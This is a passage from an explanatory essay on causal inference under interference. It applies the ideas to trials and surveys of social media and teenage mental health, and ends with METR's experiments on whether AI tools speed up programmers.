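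Observational studies can be harder to interpret, because people who use social media tend to have friends who use it. *Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) analyses cases where one person's treatment is correlated with other people's. Suppose 60% of teenagers use social media, users have 80% of their friends on it, and non-users have 30%. In the first case, users average 2 + 1 + 2.4 = 5.4 and non-users average 2 + 0 + 0.9 = 2.9. The gap of 2.5 is neither the small-scale effect, 1, nor the population-wide effect, 4. In the second case the gap is 0.5, so social media looks slightly harmful. In fact it helps each individual user, and mass adoption does four times as much harm as the gap. This example has no confounding by temperament or anything else. A researcher who knew each student's friends could separate the effect of a student's own use from that of their friends' use, but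 data sets often lack this information. Monitoring the Future, an American survey behind some of the most cited studies of social media, doesn't even record which students attend the same school.

### Joining or quitting, weeks or years

Felton points out two more gaps between the trials and the question people want to answer. Most trials ask existing users to quit or cut down, while the debate is about what happens when teenagers join social media. Most trials also last one to three weeks, while teenagers use social media for years.

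To learn how joining social media at 14 affected a 16-year-old, we would compare two years of use with no use. A typical trial instead compares two years and three weeks of use with two years of use followed by three weeks without it. Both groups have already used it for two years, so the comparison leaves out any lasting harm from those years.

Suppose each year of social media use adds 1 point of distress by teaching teenagers to compare themselves with others, and that this habit persists after they quit. Use also adds 0.5 points that disappear when they quit. After two years, a user has 2.5 points more distress than if she had never joined. Three weeks after quitting, she still has 2 points more. The trial's estimate would be a little over 0.5 points, about a fifth of the effect of joining.

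The error could also go the other way. Felton notes that people may enjoy the novelty of quitting and then return to their usual mood, in which case a short trial would overstate the long-term benefit. A longer trial would help show whether effects last, but it wouldn't address the difference between joining and quitting, since a quitting trial can't include people who have never used social media. Felton's ideal trial would encourage whole schools of children who had never used social media to stay off it for years, and leave other schools alone.

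### Blackouts and political polarisation

Some researchers who study social media as a complex system argue more broadly that small-scale trials can give misleading results about society even when every participant does exactly as asked. They compare social media to an electricity grid.

The effect of treating one town can differ from the effect of treating every town. Suppose ten connected towns each have a power station that can supply 100 megawatts, and each town uses 90. A researcher picks one town at random and adds 20 megawatts of demand. Total demand rises from 900 to 920 megawatts, the other stations cover the extra, and every town keeps its power, so the trial shows no effect of extra demand. If all ten towns add 20 megawatts, demand reaches 1,100 but the stations can supply only 1,000. One station overloads and shuts down, the other nine cannot carry the load, and soon every town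 loses power.

The single-town trial missed the blackout for several reasons. A blackout is a collective outcome that depends on total demand, not any one town's. Stations in the control towns also supplied the treated one, which caused spillover. Feedback made the failure grow over time, since each shutdown increased the load on the remaining stations. The grid's state also depends on its history. Cutting demand back to 900 would have prevented the blackout, but doing so afterwards doesn't restart the stations.

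The same researchers apply this to trials on political polarisation, whose results seem to conflict. In one, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections became less polarised. Around the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook, ran trials that changed what some users saw in their feeds. In one of these, showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources did not make them less extreme or less hostile to the other party.

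On the complex-systems view, neither result shows how Facebook affects polarisation in the country as a whole. Users with altered feeds still saw posts that their friends had chosen under the ordinary algorithm. People had also formed their opinions and picked whom to follow over many years, so changing their feeds for a few weeks might not undo Facebook's earlier effects. Politicians also adapt to what gets attention. One study found that incivility in American politicians' tweets had risen by 23%, and attributed this partly to the approval that uncivil tweets received. A trial that changes a few thousand feeds does not remove that incentive.

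This explains why the results could all be right, but it applies to both sides of the debate. Anyone who dismisses the 2020 result for these reasons can't use the 2018 one as proof that Facebook has polarised America. Whatever happens at the scale of a country, the 2020 trial is still evidence against the simpler theory that reading like-minded posts makes a person more hostile within weeks.

### Randomising whole groups

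The most direct way to estimate a population-wide effect is to randomise whole schools or towns, which is called cluster randomisation. Researchers did this with a programme to reduce conflict among students, choosing half of 56 New Jersey middle schools at random to host it. If a student's outcome depends only on what happens in her own school, each school can stand in for a whole society. In the first worked case, students would average 2 in schools where everyone quits and 6 in the other schools, and the difference of 4 is the full effect of mass use.

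This requires assuming no spillover between clusters, which is sometimes called partial interference. *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design* (2026) examined friendships in five of the New Jersey schools and found none between schools. That finding supports the assumption only if students could have named friends at other schools, and social media makes such friendships easier to maintain.

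If a fifth of every student's peers attend other schools, and half of all schools quit social media, then 10% of the peers of a student in a quitting school still use it, compared with 90% for a student in a school that didn't quit. The first student's score is 2 + 0 + 0.3 = 2.3 and the second's is 2 + 1 + 2.7 = 5.7, so the measured effect would be 3.4 instead of 4.

*Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) shows that the error grows with the number of clusters a person's contacts belong to. If a student's contacts, including those in her own school, are spread over five schools and a coin decides each school's treatment, the chance that all five quit is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, and the chance that none quits is the same. About 94% of people in her position would therefore have contacts in both treated and untreated schools, which matches neither of the situations the researcher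 wants to compare. Cluster randomisation solves the problem only if the clusters match the network through which people influence each other.

One remedy is to analyse mainly people whose friends all belong to their own cluster. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) develops this idea, mostly under the assumption that people influence only their direct contacts. An analysis that relies on this assumption would miss the effect of a rumour or fashion that spreads through friends of friends. Students with no friends outside their school may also differ from those with many, so the researcher must either adjust for the difference or estimate the effect only for less connected students.

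*Optimal Design under Interference, Homophily, and Robustness Trade-offs* (2026) emphasises that randomising groups also reduces precision, because people in a group tend to be alike. If 5% of the variation in distress lies between schools, a trial with 20 schools of 200 students is about as informative as one that randomises 365 students individually. (The standard formula divides the 4,000 students by 1 + 199 × 0.05.) Researchers can gain precision by using smaller clusters, but more friendships then cross cluster boundaries.

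The IRL trial in Bradford, England, has made this trade-off. According to ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), an entry in a public registry of trials, researchers plan to randomise 30 to 36 year groups of pupils aged 12 to 15 in 10 to 12 schools. For six weeks, an app will limit the treated year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it from 9pm to 7am. Every school will have at least one year group in each arm, so differences between schools won't bias the comparison. But pupils in the two arms will share playgrounds, buses and sometimes homes. If a restricted pupil's friends in an unrestricted year group keep showing her videos, or spend less time online themselves because she does, the estimate will be smaller than the effect of restricting the whole school.

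The treatment is also milder than the one in the ideal trial. The app still allows an hour of social media a day and, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*, won't restrict messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Pupils can therefore stay in touch with friends, which should reduce the harm from being left out. The trial will provide more evidence than earlier ones about what happens when a group cuts down together, but it won't show the effects of years of use or of never joining social media.

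Researchers can also measure spillovers directly by randomising twice. They first randomly choose the schools where nobody quits and the schools where half the students do, and then randomly choose which students quit in the second group. In the first worked case, students who carry on using social media score 6 in schools where nobody quits and 4.5 in schools where half do. The difference of 1.5 is entirely due to their peers. If the effect is proportional to the number of peers who quit, it would be 3 when they all do, which the ordinary trial couldn't measure. If it isn't proportional, for instance because a student feels left out until most of her friends have quit too, the researchers would need more schools with other shares of quitters.

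### Rollouts and models

Researchers cannot randomise a decade of smartphone use, but they can study changes that reach some places before others, such as the spread of broadband, school phone bans or national age limits for social media. The identifying assumption is usually parallel trends, and the comparison also requires that changes in the early places do not affect the late ones.

Comparing places can also miss part of the effect. Suppose mass adoption adds 4 points of distress through friendships in a town, and another point because national news outlets respond with gloomier coverage that reaches everybody. Distress rises by 5 points in towns that adopt early and by 1 in towns that haven't adopted yet. The difference is 4, because the subtraction removes the 1-point rise that both groups share. Cluster trials have the same limit, since a hundred schools giving up social media won't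 change what newspapers print or how platforms design their feeds.

A school phone ban doesn't stop students using social media at home, and under an age limit of 16, younger teenagers still have older friends and siblings online. Felton adds that the assumptions behind these designs are most believable over short periods, while people care about the long-term effects. Even so, he expects that if scale matters, studies of whole schools or countries will find larger effects than similar studies of individuals, and researchers can check this.

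When there is no suitable comparison, researchers can build a model of how people influence each other and simulate a change to the whole system. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) did this because nobody can systematically alter both the structure and the algorithm of a real platform. It kept the simulated users the same and changed only the platform, so differences in the results come from the platform. These findings apply to real platforms only if real people behave like the simulated ones.

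Trials can make such models more believable by supplying some of their numbers. Researchers modelled the spread of misinformation on Twitter during the 2020 election to estimate the effect of attaching fact-checking notes to posts. They took the reduction in sharing caused by notes from experiments. The model predicted that notes would hardly change how much misinformation people saw, because posts by influential accounts would spread widely before a note appeared. Later observational work also found that notes were too slow to reduce engagement much. The agreement supports the model more strongly because its prediction did not rely on those observations. But it covers only one outcome, and a model of teenage distress would first need a reliable estimate of how much friends affect each other.

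### Large spillovers also need evidence

The two worked cases show that a small-scale effect of 1 is compatible with a much larger population-wide effect. It is also compatible with a population-wide effect in the opposite direction. Suppose the formula were distress = 2 + own use − 3 × share, perhaps because a platform becomes more useful and its owner removes more harmful posts as more people join. A small-scale trial would then find that social media adds 1 point of distress, even though mass adoption had reduced distress by 2. Because the trial would give the same result in either case, it can't show whether mass adoption raised or lowered distress. Felton claims only that the small effects in existing trials are weak evidence against the idea that social media harmed a generation. Those effects aren't evidence for the idea either.

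The claim that spillovers are large can be tested. Suppose mass adoption raised teenagers' distress by 0.5 standard deviations, and trials correctly estimate the effect of a teenager's own use at 0.1. If spillover explains the remaining 0.4, teenagers who never joined should have become almost as distressed as those who did. If their distress has hardly changed, spillover on that scale is implausible. The check isn't conclusive, because the few teenagers who abstain may be unusual, and because years of use, rather than peers, could explain some of the remaining effect. It would still be more informative than asserting that trials must miss most of the harm.

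A few studies have compared quitting social media alone with quitting together. Princeton University and the research firm SMRC assigned 1,502 adult users in 30 Indonesian cities to quit for a month, either alone or with any household members who agreed, or to keep using it. SMRC's slide deck *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* ("The effect of social media on mental health", 2026) reports how each quitting group changed relative to the controls.

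| Change relative to controls, in points out of 100 | Quit alone | Quit with household |
|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Anxiety | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Depression | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Sleep quality | +2.5 | +3.9 |

Felton calls this trial suggestive evidence that large-scale interventions have larger effects per person. The overall figure is twice as large for households, and only they had a statistically significant improvement in wellbeing. But the household group had 701 people and the other had 399, so an effect of the same size would reach significance more easily among households. The slides don't include a test of the difference between the two groups, and depression fell more among people who quit alone. If wellbeing scores typically moved up or down by 12 points over the month for other reasons, the margin of error around the 0.8-point difference would be about 1.5 points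 either way.

The trial may also understate the effect of quitting together. Felton reports that only about a third of the other household members complied, and a household is much smaller than a circle of friends. Still, the result is compatible with either a substantial benefit from quitting together or none, so it is not evidence of large spillovers. The 2010 election trial is much stronger evidence that people influence each other through social media, but it concerned voting, which may spread between friends more or less easily than distress does.

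The small-scale effect is also the right one for many decisions. A parent deciding whether to let a daughter open an account can't change what her classmates do, so the relevant comparison is between her joining and not joining while their behaviour stays the same. In the second worked case, an ordinary trial would correctly show that a student in a school full of users would feel worse if she quit alone. A government considering a ban needs the population-wide effect, and in the same school a ban would make her feel better. A similar distinction applies to an employer choosing software and a government planning for AI's effect on jobs, since one firm's gains may come at another's expense.

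Some choices are made by a small group rather than by one person or a whole society. A group of parents might agree to keep their children off social media together, and Felton suggests trials that assign a teenager and her closest friends to the same treatment. If most spillovers come from close friends, as they did in the election trial, such a trial could show much of the benefit of a school-wide change with far fewer people. In the second worked case, a student benefits from quitting once more than a third of her peers quit with her. She scores 4 when everybody is online and 2 + 3 × (1 − q) when she quits along with a share q of her peers, which is less than 4 when q is greater than ⅓.

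## Social media and teenagers' mental health

Depression, distress and self-harm have become more common among American teenagers since about 2012, around the time smartphones made social media constantly available to them. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, his colleague Zach Rausch and the psychologist Jean Twenge argue that the mass adoption of social media caused much of this decline in mental health. The psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski and Christopher Ferguson are unconvinced. In Felton's summary, they argue that surveys find only weak links between social media use and poor mental health, and trials find only small benefits from quitting, so something else must explain most of the decline.

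Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that ordinary use is not reasonably safe for adolescents. They separately argue that the spread of social media in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the later rise in mental illness, but accept that this is harder to establish.

The two questions have different estimands. In a survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 25% of American teenage girls said social media harmed their mental health, and 52% of teenagers said it made them feel more accepted or supported. Haidt and Rausch argue that the benefits don't matter for safety, since many teenagers would also report benefits from alcohol. But the benefits do matter for a national average, which reflects gains as well as losses. A product can harm millions of people and leave the average unchanged, just as heart transplants harmed some members of Zeus's family but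 had no average effect.

The historical claim is about the effect of using social media for years, starting in early adolescence, while nearly everyone else uses it too. No study has measured that effect directly, so each side relies on studies that measured something else.

### Surveys of heavy and light users

Most surveys find that heavy users of social media have worse mental health than light users. Haidt and Rausch cite a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, in which girls who used social media for more than five hours a day were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as girls who used it for less than one. Critics often cite an analysis by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, who pooled 226 studies and found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and overall wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch reply that this measure combines anxiety and depression with outcomes such as social wellbeing.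 In the same analysis, the correlation was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety.

These figures can all be right because they describe different outcomes and different people. A correlation of 0.13 means that social media use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression (0.13² = 0.017), but the risk of depression can still differ greatly between the heaviest and lightest users.

These figures are causal effects only if heavy and light users would have been equally depressed had they used social media equally. Depression may itself lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones. Odgers has written that, in studies following people over time, earlier mental health problems predict later social media use and not the reverse. Haidt and Rausch say that the three studies she cites don't support this, and list others in which heavy use came before an increase in symptoms. Anyone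 can check what the studies found, but even when heavy use comes first, something else may have caused both. For example, a teenager whose parents are separating may spend more time online now and become depressed next year.

Surveys that critics cite have similar problems. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) describes an Australian study of over 100,000 adolescents in which moderate users had the best wellbeing. Among boys in the last three years of school, the odds of low wellbeing were 3.00 times as high for non-users as for moderate users, and 1.79 times as high among girls. But a 17-year-old who uses no social media is unusual, and may have few friends to talk to there. If confounding is a reason to dismiss the British figure of 2.65, it is also a reason to dismiss the Australian 3.00.

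The other study Techdirt describes followed 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. Increases in a pupil's social media use did not lead to more anxiety or depression the following year. This is better evidence against a delayed effect of a pupil's own use. The study would miss harm that appeared and faded within the year, and any harm to the whole year group from classmates' use.

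### Trials of quitting

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in which a randomly chosen group deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends, and reported higher wellbeing. They also used Facebook much less after the trial ended.

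*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger trials, run before the 2020 presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week. After the election, participants reported in a survey how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

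| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the index, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Fall in time on the platform, in minutes a day | 37 | 20 |
| Fall in time on all apps, in minutes a day | 9 | About 0 |

The improvements are equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is statistically secure. The Instagram result has a p-value of 0.016 by itself, but 0.14 after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes.

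Both figures are complier effects. They compare never using the platform with using it as much as the controls did, among people who stayed off because of the payment. Both groups took the first week off, so their treatment differed for five weeks.

People who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, so the trial compared Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and others. Its control group spent 126 minutes a day on social media apps, about 25 of them on Instagram. If every platform were equally harmful per minute, a trial like this would find no effect, however large their combined harm. The Instagram estimate is therefore evidence that Instagram is only slightly worse than its substitutes, but not that social media is nearly harmless.

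The trials also can't show much about teenagers, since every participant was at least 18. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group. This fits Haidt's concern about girls, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062). Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the trials, so the results may not apply to adult users in general either.

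Allcott and colleagues also used their own data to test survey methods, much as LaLonde did for job training. Comparing users with similar recorded characteristics, or following the same people over time, produced estimates that erred in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a strong reason to give both sides' surveys less weight.

### Why the trials seem to disagree

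Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.197. He concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that cutting down on social media improves mental health. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, divided the same studies by the length of the break. According to Haidt and Rausch, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse (−0.175) and longer ones made them feel better (0.156). If giving up social media causes something like withdrawal for a few days, an average over breaks of all lengths isn't useful.

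Haidt and Rausch prefer an analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, which found improvements of 0.19 for depression, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.22 for wellbeing, three to seven times the estimates from the 2020 trials. Cutting down on all social media may help more than leaving one platform, but weaknesses in small trials could also exaggerate the benefit. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a review of ten trials, found that only four kept participants in the analysis if they ignored their instructions, and excluding such participants undoes the random assignment.

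Lack of blinding is another weakness. In HealthDay's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health*, Ferguson argues that people in a study of a one-week break probably just gave the answers the researchers expected. The 2020 trials reduced this problem by asking both groups to deactivate, though for different lengths of time.

Studies without a randomised control group are weaker still. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, 295 of 373 young adults chose to take a week off social media, and their depression scores fell by 0.37 standard deviations, six times the Facebook effect. Attributing this fall to the break assumes that their scores would otherwise have stayed the same. But people who sign up when they feel bad often feel better a week later anyway.

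The two sides also disagree about whether an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small. Haidt and Rausch use a wellbeing scale with an average of about 51 and a standard deviation of about 7, on which a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7% of people score below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations would cut that share to 5.0%, or by about a third. Raising it by 0.060 standard deviations, the Facebook estimate, would cut the share to 6.8%, or by about a tenth.

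So a modest change in the average can make a large difference to the number of people with severe problems. But the calculation assumes that everyone gains equally. If the people near 41 gained nothing and happier people gained more, the average could rise just as much without any fall in depression.

### When people don't cut down

Four recent experiments tried to reproduce an influential 2018 result in which students who limited their social media use became less lonely. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes the experiments, which *Clinical Psychological Science* has accepted for publication. In the first three, researchers recruited 644 iPhone users under 30 and randomly asked some of them to limit social media for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day, down from nearly three hours. Of the 346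 people with a limit who provided later data, only 10% kept to it in at least one week.

In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half the people with a limit didn't meet it on any of the 21 days, and their use was not significantly lower than the control group's. Wellbeing didn't differ between the groups in any of the four experiments.

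These experiments are useful evidence about the intention-to-treat effect, which here means the effect of asking young adults to cut down on social media. Doctors and parents should expect little from that advice alone. The experiments provide almost no information about the effect of actually cutting down. With 229 people, the margin of error for the difference in wellbeing is about ±0.26 standard deviations. If the request led an extra 10% of people to cut down, the complier effect, meaning the effect on those people, would be the difference divided by 0.1. It could then be anywhere from −2.6 to +2.6 standard deviations.

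In another trial, people did follow instructions. PsyPost reports that a limit of an hour a day halved their social media use, a cut of 78 minutes on average, and that they became less lonely. But the analysis included only the 219 people who finished the study, so dropout could have biased the result.

### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used a natural experiment that comes closer to the historical claim. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004, then at other elite universities, and later at many more colleges. The researchers combined the opening dates with a long-running survey of students and estimated that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

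This is an effect of joining, not quitting, and it includes the influence of friends because a whole campus got access together. But the students were past early adolescence, and the site had no news feed and less than a hundredth of its later number of users. Haidt's supporters can argue that modern platforms must be worse, and they may be right, but the study can't show this.

The main assumption is parallel trends. In *thefacebook and mental health trends*, Dean Eckles, a researcher who has worked for Facebook, doubts that it holds. To protect colleges' privacy, the survey's owners told the researchers only which of four groups each student's college was in, based on the semester when Facebook arrived there. Much of the clearest evidence comes from comparing the first group, which included Harvard and Duke, with the last, which included many community colleges. Before Facebook existed,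 students in the first group already had worse mental health than those in the last, by about as much as the estimated effect. If that gap was growing for other reasons, such as greater use of other websites at elite universities, the estimated effect of Facebook would include that growth.

Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.14 and is compatible with both the original estimate and no effect. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin replied that the first group may have suffered more because it had Facebook for longer and included more vulnerable students, so excluding it would make the estimate too low. But if those students were more vulnerable, their mental health may also have followed a different trend even without Facebook, which is Eckles's concern. He suggests using Rambachan and Roth's sensitivity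 analysis.

Haidt and Rausch also cite studies of the arrival of fast internet, most of which found that young people's mental health got worse. One American study, covering 2000 to 2008, found an improvement, which it attributed mainly to better local job prospects. That explanation is reasonable, but fast internet affects jobs, gaming and sleep in other places too, so each of these studies needs an extra assumption to attribute its result to social media in particular.

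### Would students pay to be rid of it?

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to leave a platform. Haidt and Rausch report that the average was $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 for Instagram. When students were asked about leaving together with most others on their campus, the average fell below zero, meaning that on average they would pay for this to happen. For each platform, more than half said they would prefer a world without it.

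This resembles the earlier example of a school where students are better off if they quit together but not if they quit alone. A critic who infers from trials of people quitting alone that mass adoption did little damage has to assume that such spillovers are small, and these answers are a reason to doubt that assumption.

The estimand, however, is what students would pay, not how depressed they are. Someone might pay to escape an app that wastes her evenings even if it doesn't affect her mental health. The estimate also depends on students correctly predicting life on a campus without TikTok, which hardly any had experienced. Students had a financial reason to answer honestly, but that doesn't make their predictions accurate.

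### Age limits and school phone bans

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. *Early days, early insights*, by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is the first report of an official evaluation that will follow more than 4,000 children, each with a parent or carer, for over two years. It compares answers from just before the rule took effect with answers from March and April 2026.

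| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52% | 42% |
| Used a restricted platform | 86% | 81% |
| Used social media at least daily | 61% | 58% |

Time with friends and family, sport, and signs of problematic internet use hardly changed, while messaging and online gaming increased. About half the children who kept their accounts said that the platform hadn't checked their age. eSafety says that effective age checks, a key assumption of the policy, are not yet in place.

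We can read these changes as effects of the rule only if we assume that nothing would have changed without it. This is doubtful even over a few months. A new school year had begun by the second survey, and the children were older. If account ownership would otherwise have risen by 2 points, the rule reduced it by 12 points rather than 10.

The absence of wider changes is weak evidence against age limits, because the share of children using the platforms fell by only 5 percentage points. If each child who stopped gained 0.2 standard deviations of wellbeing, the average gain across all children would be 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 standard deviations. That is too small to detect in a survey of 4,000 children, which typically has a margin of error of about 0.03 standard deviations. Spillovers could make the gain larger, but probably not while four in five children still use the platforms.

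Children's and parents' opinions don't settle the question either. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Australia social media ban* (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of two waves. Most parents and children reported benefits for children's mental health, although half the children had kept at least some accounts. In eSafety's survey, almost two thirds of children reported no impact. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes similar reports of better sleep and mood from the British government's pilots, in which 13- to 17-year-olds tried restrictions such as 15 minutes of social media a day. But those pilots relied on interviews, and the teenagers knew what the restrictions were meant to achieve.

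Better enforcement would make later results from Australia more informative, as would a comparison group. Researchers could compare Australian teenagers with teenagers in countries without an age limit, assuming the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the Australian law. They will have to act quickly, because several other governments are pursuing similar laws. They could also compare Australians just under 16 with those just over, but this would estimate only the small-scale effect of being just too young for an account.

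The reasons schools ban phones can bias evaluations of the bans. If head teachers tend to ban phones after an unusually bad year, distress would probably fall the next year anyway, and a comparison with other schools would make the ban look effective. A school that bans phones may also tighten other rules. Haidt and Rausch say that removing phones from schools is beginning to produce educational benefits, but better exam results wouldn't show that students are less depressed. American teenagers spend nearly five hours a day on social media. If one of those hours is at school, a ban removes at most about a fifth of their use, so even a well-run evaluation would estimate the effect of a fairly small change.

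### What the disagreements are about

| Point in dispute | Kind of disagreement | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Whether heavy use comes before depression in the published studies | Facts | Checking the studies that each side cites |
| How much a few weeks off social media improves mood | Facts | Large trials that analyse everyone they assigned |
| Whether elite universities and community colleges would have changed alike without Facebook | Assumptions | Sensitivity analysis, and outcomes Facebook couldn't affect |
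| Whether the effect of quitting alone is a guide to the effect of mass adoption | Estimand | Trials of whole groups, preferably lasting years |
| Whether 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect | Judgement about importance | Agreeing which outcomes matter and for whom |

Researchers are working on the fourth point. Besides the Bradford trial, *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity* describes a plan to randomise whole groups of friends, who will limit their phone use to an hour a day for four weeks. The treatment covers most leisure screen use, so even a clear result won't isolate the effect of social media.

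The evidence supports the critics on several points. Surveys are a poor guide to causes here, and the largest trials found much smaller effects than the small trials that Haidt and Rausch rely on. The largest trials weaken the case that adults benefit much from leaving a single platform for a few weeks, but they are much weaker evidence about teenagers, all platforms together or a decade of mass use.

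The evidence also partly supports Haidt and Rausch. Trials lasting a week or more usually find some benefit from quitting, the college study points to harm when a whole campus joins, and students' answers suggest that other people's use makes it harder to leave. But Haidt and Rausch lack a credible estimate of the total effect. Allcott and colleagues note that psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The college study's estimate of 0.085 standard deviations would account for 23% of that if it were correct and applied to today's platforms, but both are uncertain.

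Haidt and Rausch ask readers to judge whether social media is probably unsafe, as a civil court would, rather than demand proof beyond reasonable doubt. They argue that making children wait until 16 has few downsides, while wrongly declaring the platforms safe could harm millions. This is a good argument for acting on uncertain evidence about safety, but it doesn't make the historical claim any more likely to be true.

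Critics also need evidence for a different cause. Another chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), which includes Haidt and Rausch's essay, reports that going from a low to a high sense of belonging at school raises British and Irish girls' life satisfaction four times as much as going from high to low social media use. These are associations from surveys. Even if they are causal, belonging can explain a decline over time only if belonging itself fell, however much it matters to each girl. If it did fall, social media may be one of the reasons, in which case the loss of belonging is part of how social media did harm and not a rival explanation.

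Felton adds that the historical claim is about attribution, or how much of a past change was due to one cause. Trials estimate what a cause does, but attribution also requires knowing what would have happened without it. Haidt also blames the loss of independent play. Suppose social media alone would have increased teenagers' distress by 0.1 standard deviations, and the loss of play alone by 0.1, but together they increased it by 0.37 because children who rarely play outside spend more time online. Without social media, the increase would have been 0.1 instead of 0.37, so social media caused 73% of it. By the same reasoning, the loss of play also caused 73%. Two researchers could therefore agree on all these facts and correctly attribute most of the increase to different causes.

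## AI, programmers' speed and young people's jobs

The effect of AI on people's work looks easier to study than that of social media on a generation. Programmers finish most tasks within hours, so a researcher can randomly allow or forbid AI on each one and record the time. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a trial in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced programmers slower. When METR repeated the trial later that year with better tools, AI seemed to save time, but METR called the result unreliable, partly because a growing number of programmers refused to work without AI.

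### The same trial, run twice

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with programmers who contribute to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI, and they recorded how long the work took. Because each programmer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between programmers could not easily bias the comparison.

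| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning programmers | Late 2025, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time per task with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

The late-2025 trial covered more than 800 tasks, but both of its intervals include zero. The difference between +19% and −18% is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance alone. Better tools are one possible explanation, but the programmers who took part, the tasks they submitted and their pay had also changed, and random assignment within each trial does not make the two trials comparable.

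### Which way each problem pushes the estimate

When programmers refuse to take part, the trial loses the people who expect the most from AI. According to METR (2026), a growing share of programmers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. As with any trial of volunteers, the estimate can be correct only for those who joined. If those who refused do gain more from AI, the trial understates the average benefit.

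In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the programmers who joined also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand, and AI cuts four of them to one hour each but makes no difference to the other six. AI then reduces her total from 40 hours to 28, a saving of 30%. If she withholds three of the four tasks that AI would shorten, the remaining seven take 28 hours by hand and 25 with AI, a saving of only 11%. The random draw is still valid for the seven tasks she submitted, but they understate the saving across all ten.

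The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse, because the lower rate compensates programmers less for giving up a tool they like. By cutting pay, METR also changed the terms of the trial while the tools were changing.

Unfinished tasks push the estimate in the same direction. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest ones, the average time without AI looks too short, so AI seems to save less time than it does.

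The direction of the bias is less clear for programmers who ran several AI agents at once, which are programs that carry out a task by themselves. Suppose a task would take an hour by hand and also takes an agent an hour, during which the programmer spends 20 minutes instructing and checking it and 40 on something else. AI appears to save no time if the programmer records the full hour, and two thirds of the time if they record 20 minutes. METR doesn't know which method each programmer used. Some also said the finished work differed in quality or in the number of tests they wrote, in which case the trial compared the time taken to make different products.

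METR concluded that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the benefit for these programmers. This assumes that the people and tasks missing from the trial would have gained more than those in it, which is likely but not certain. Programmers can be badly wrong about AI, as in early 2025, when they misjudged its effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

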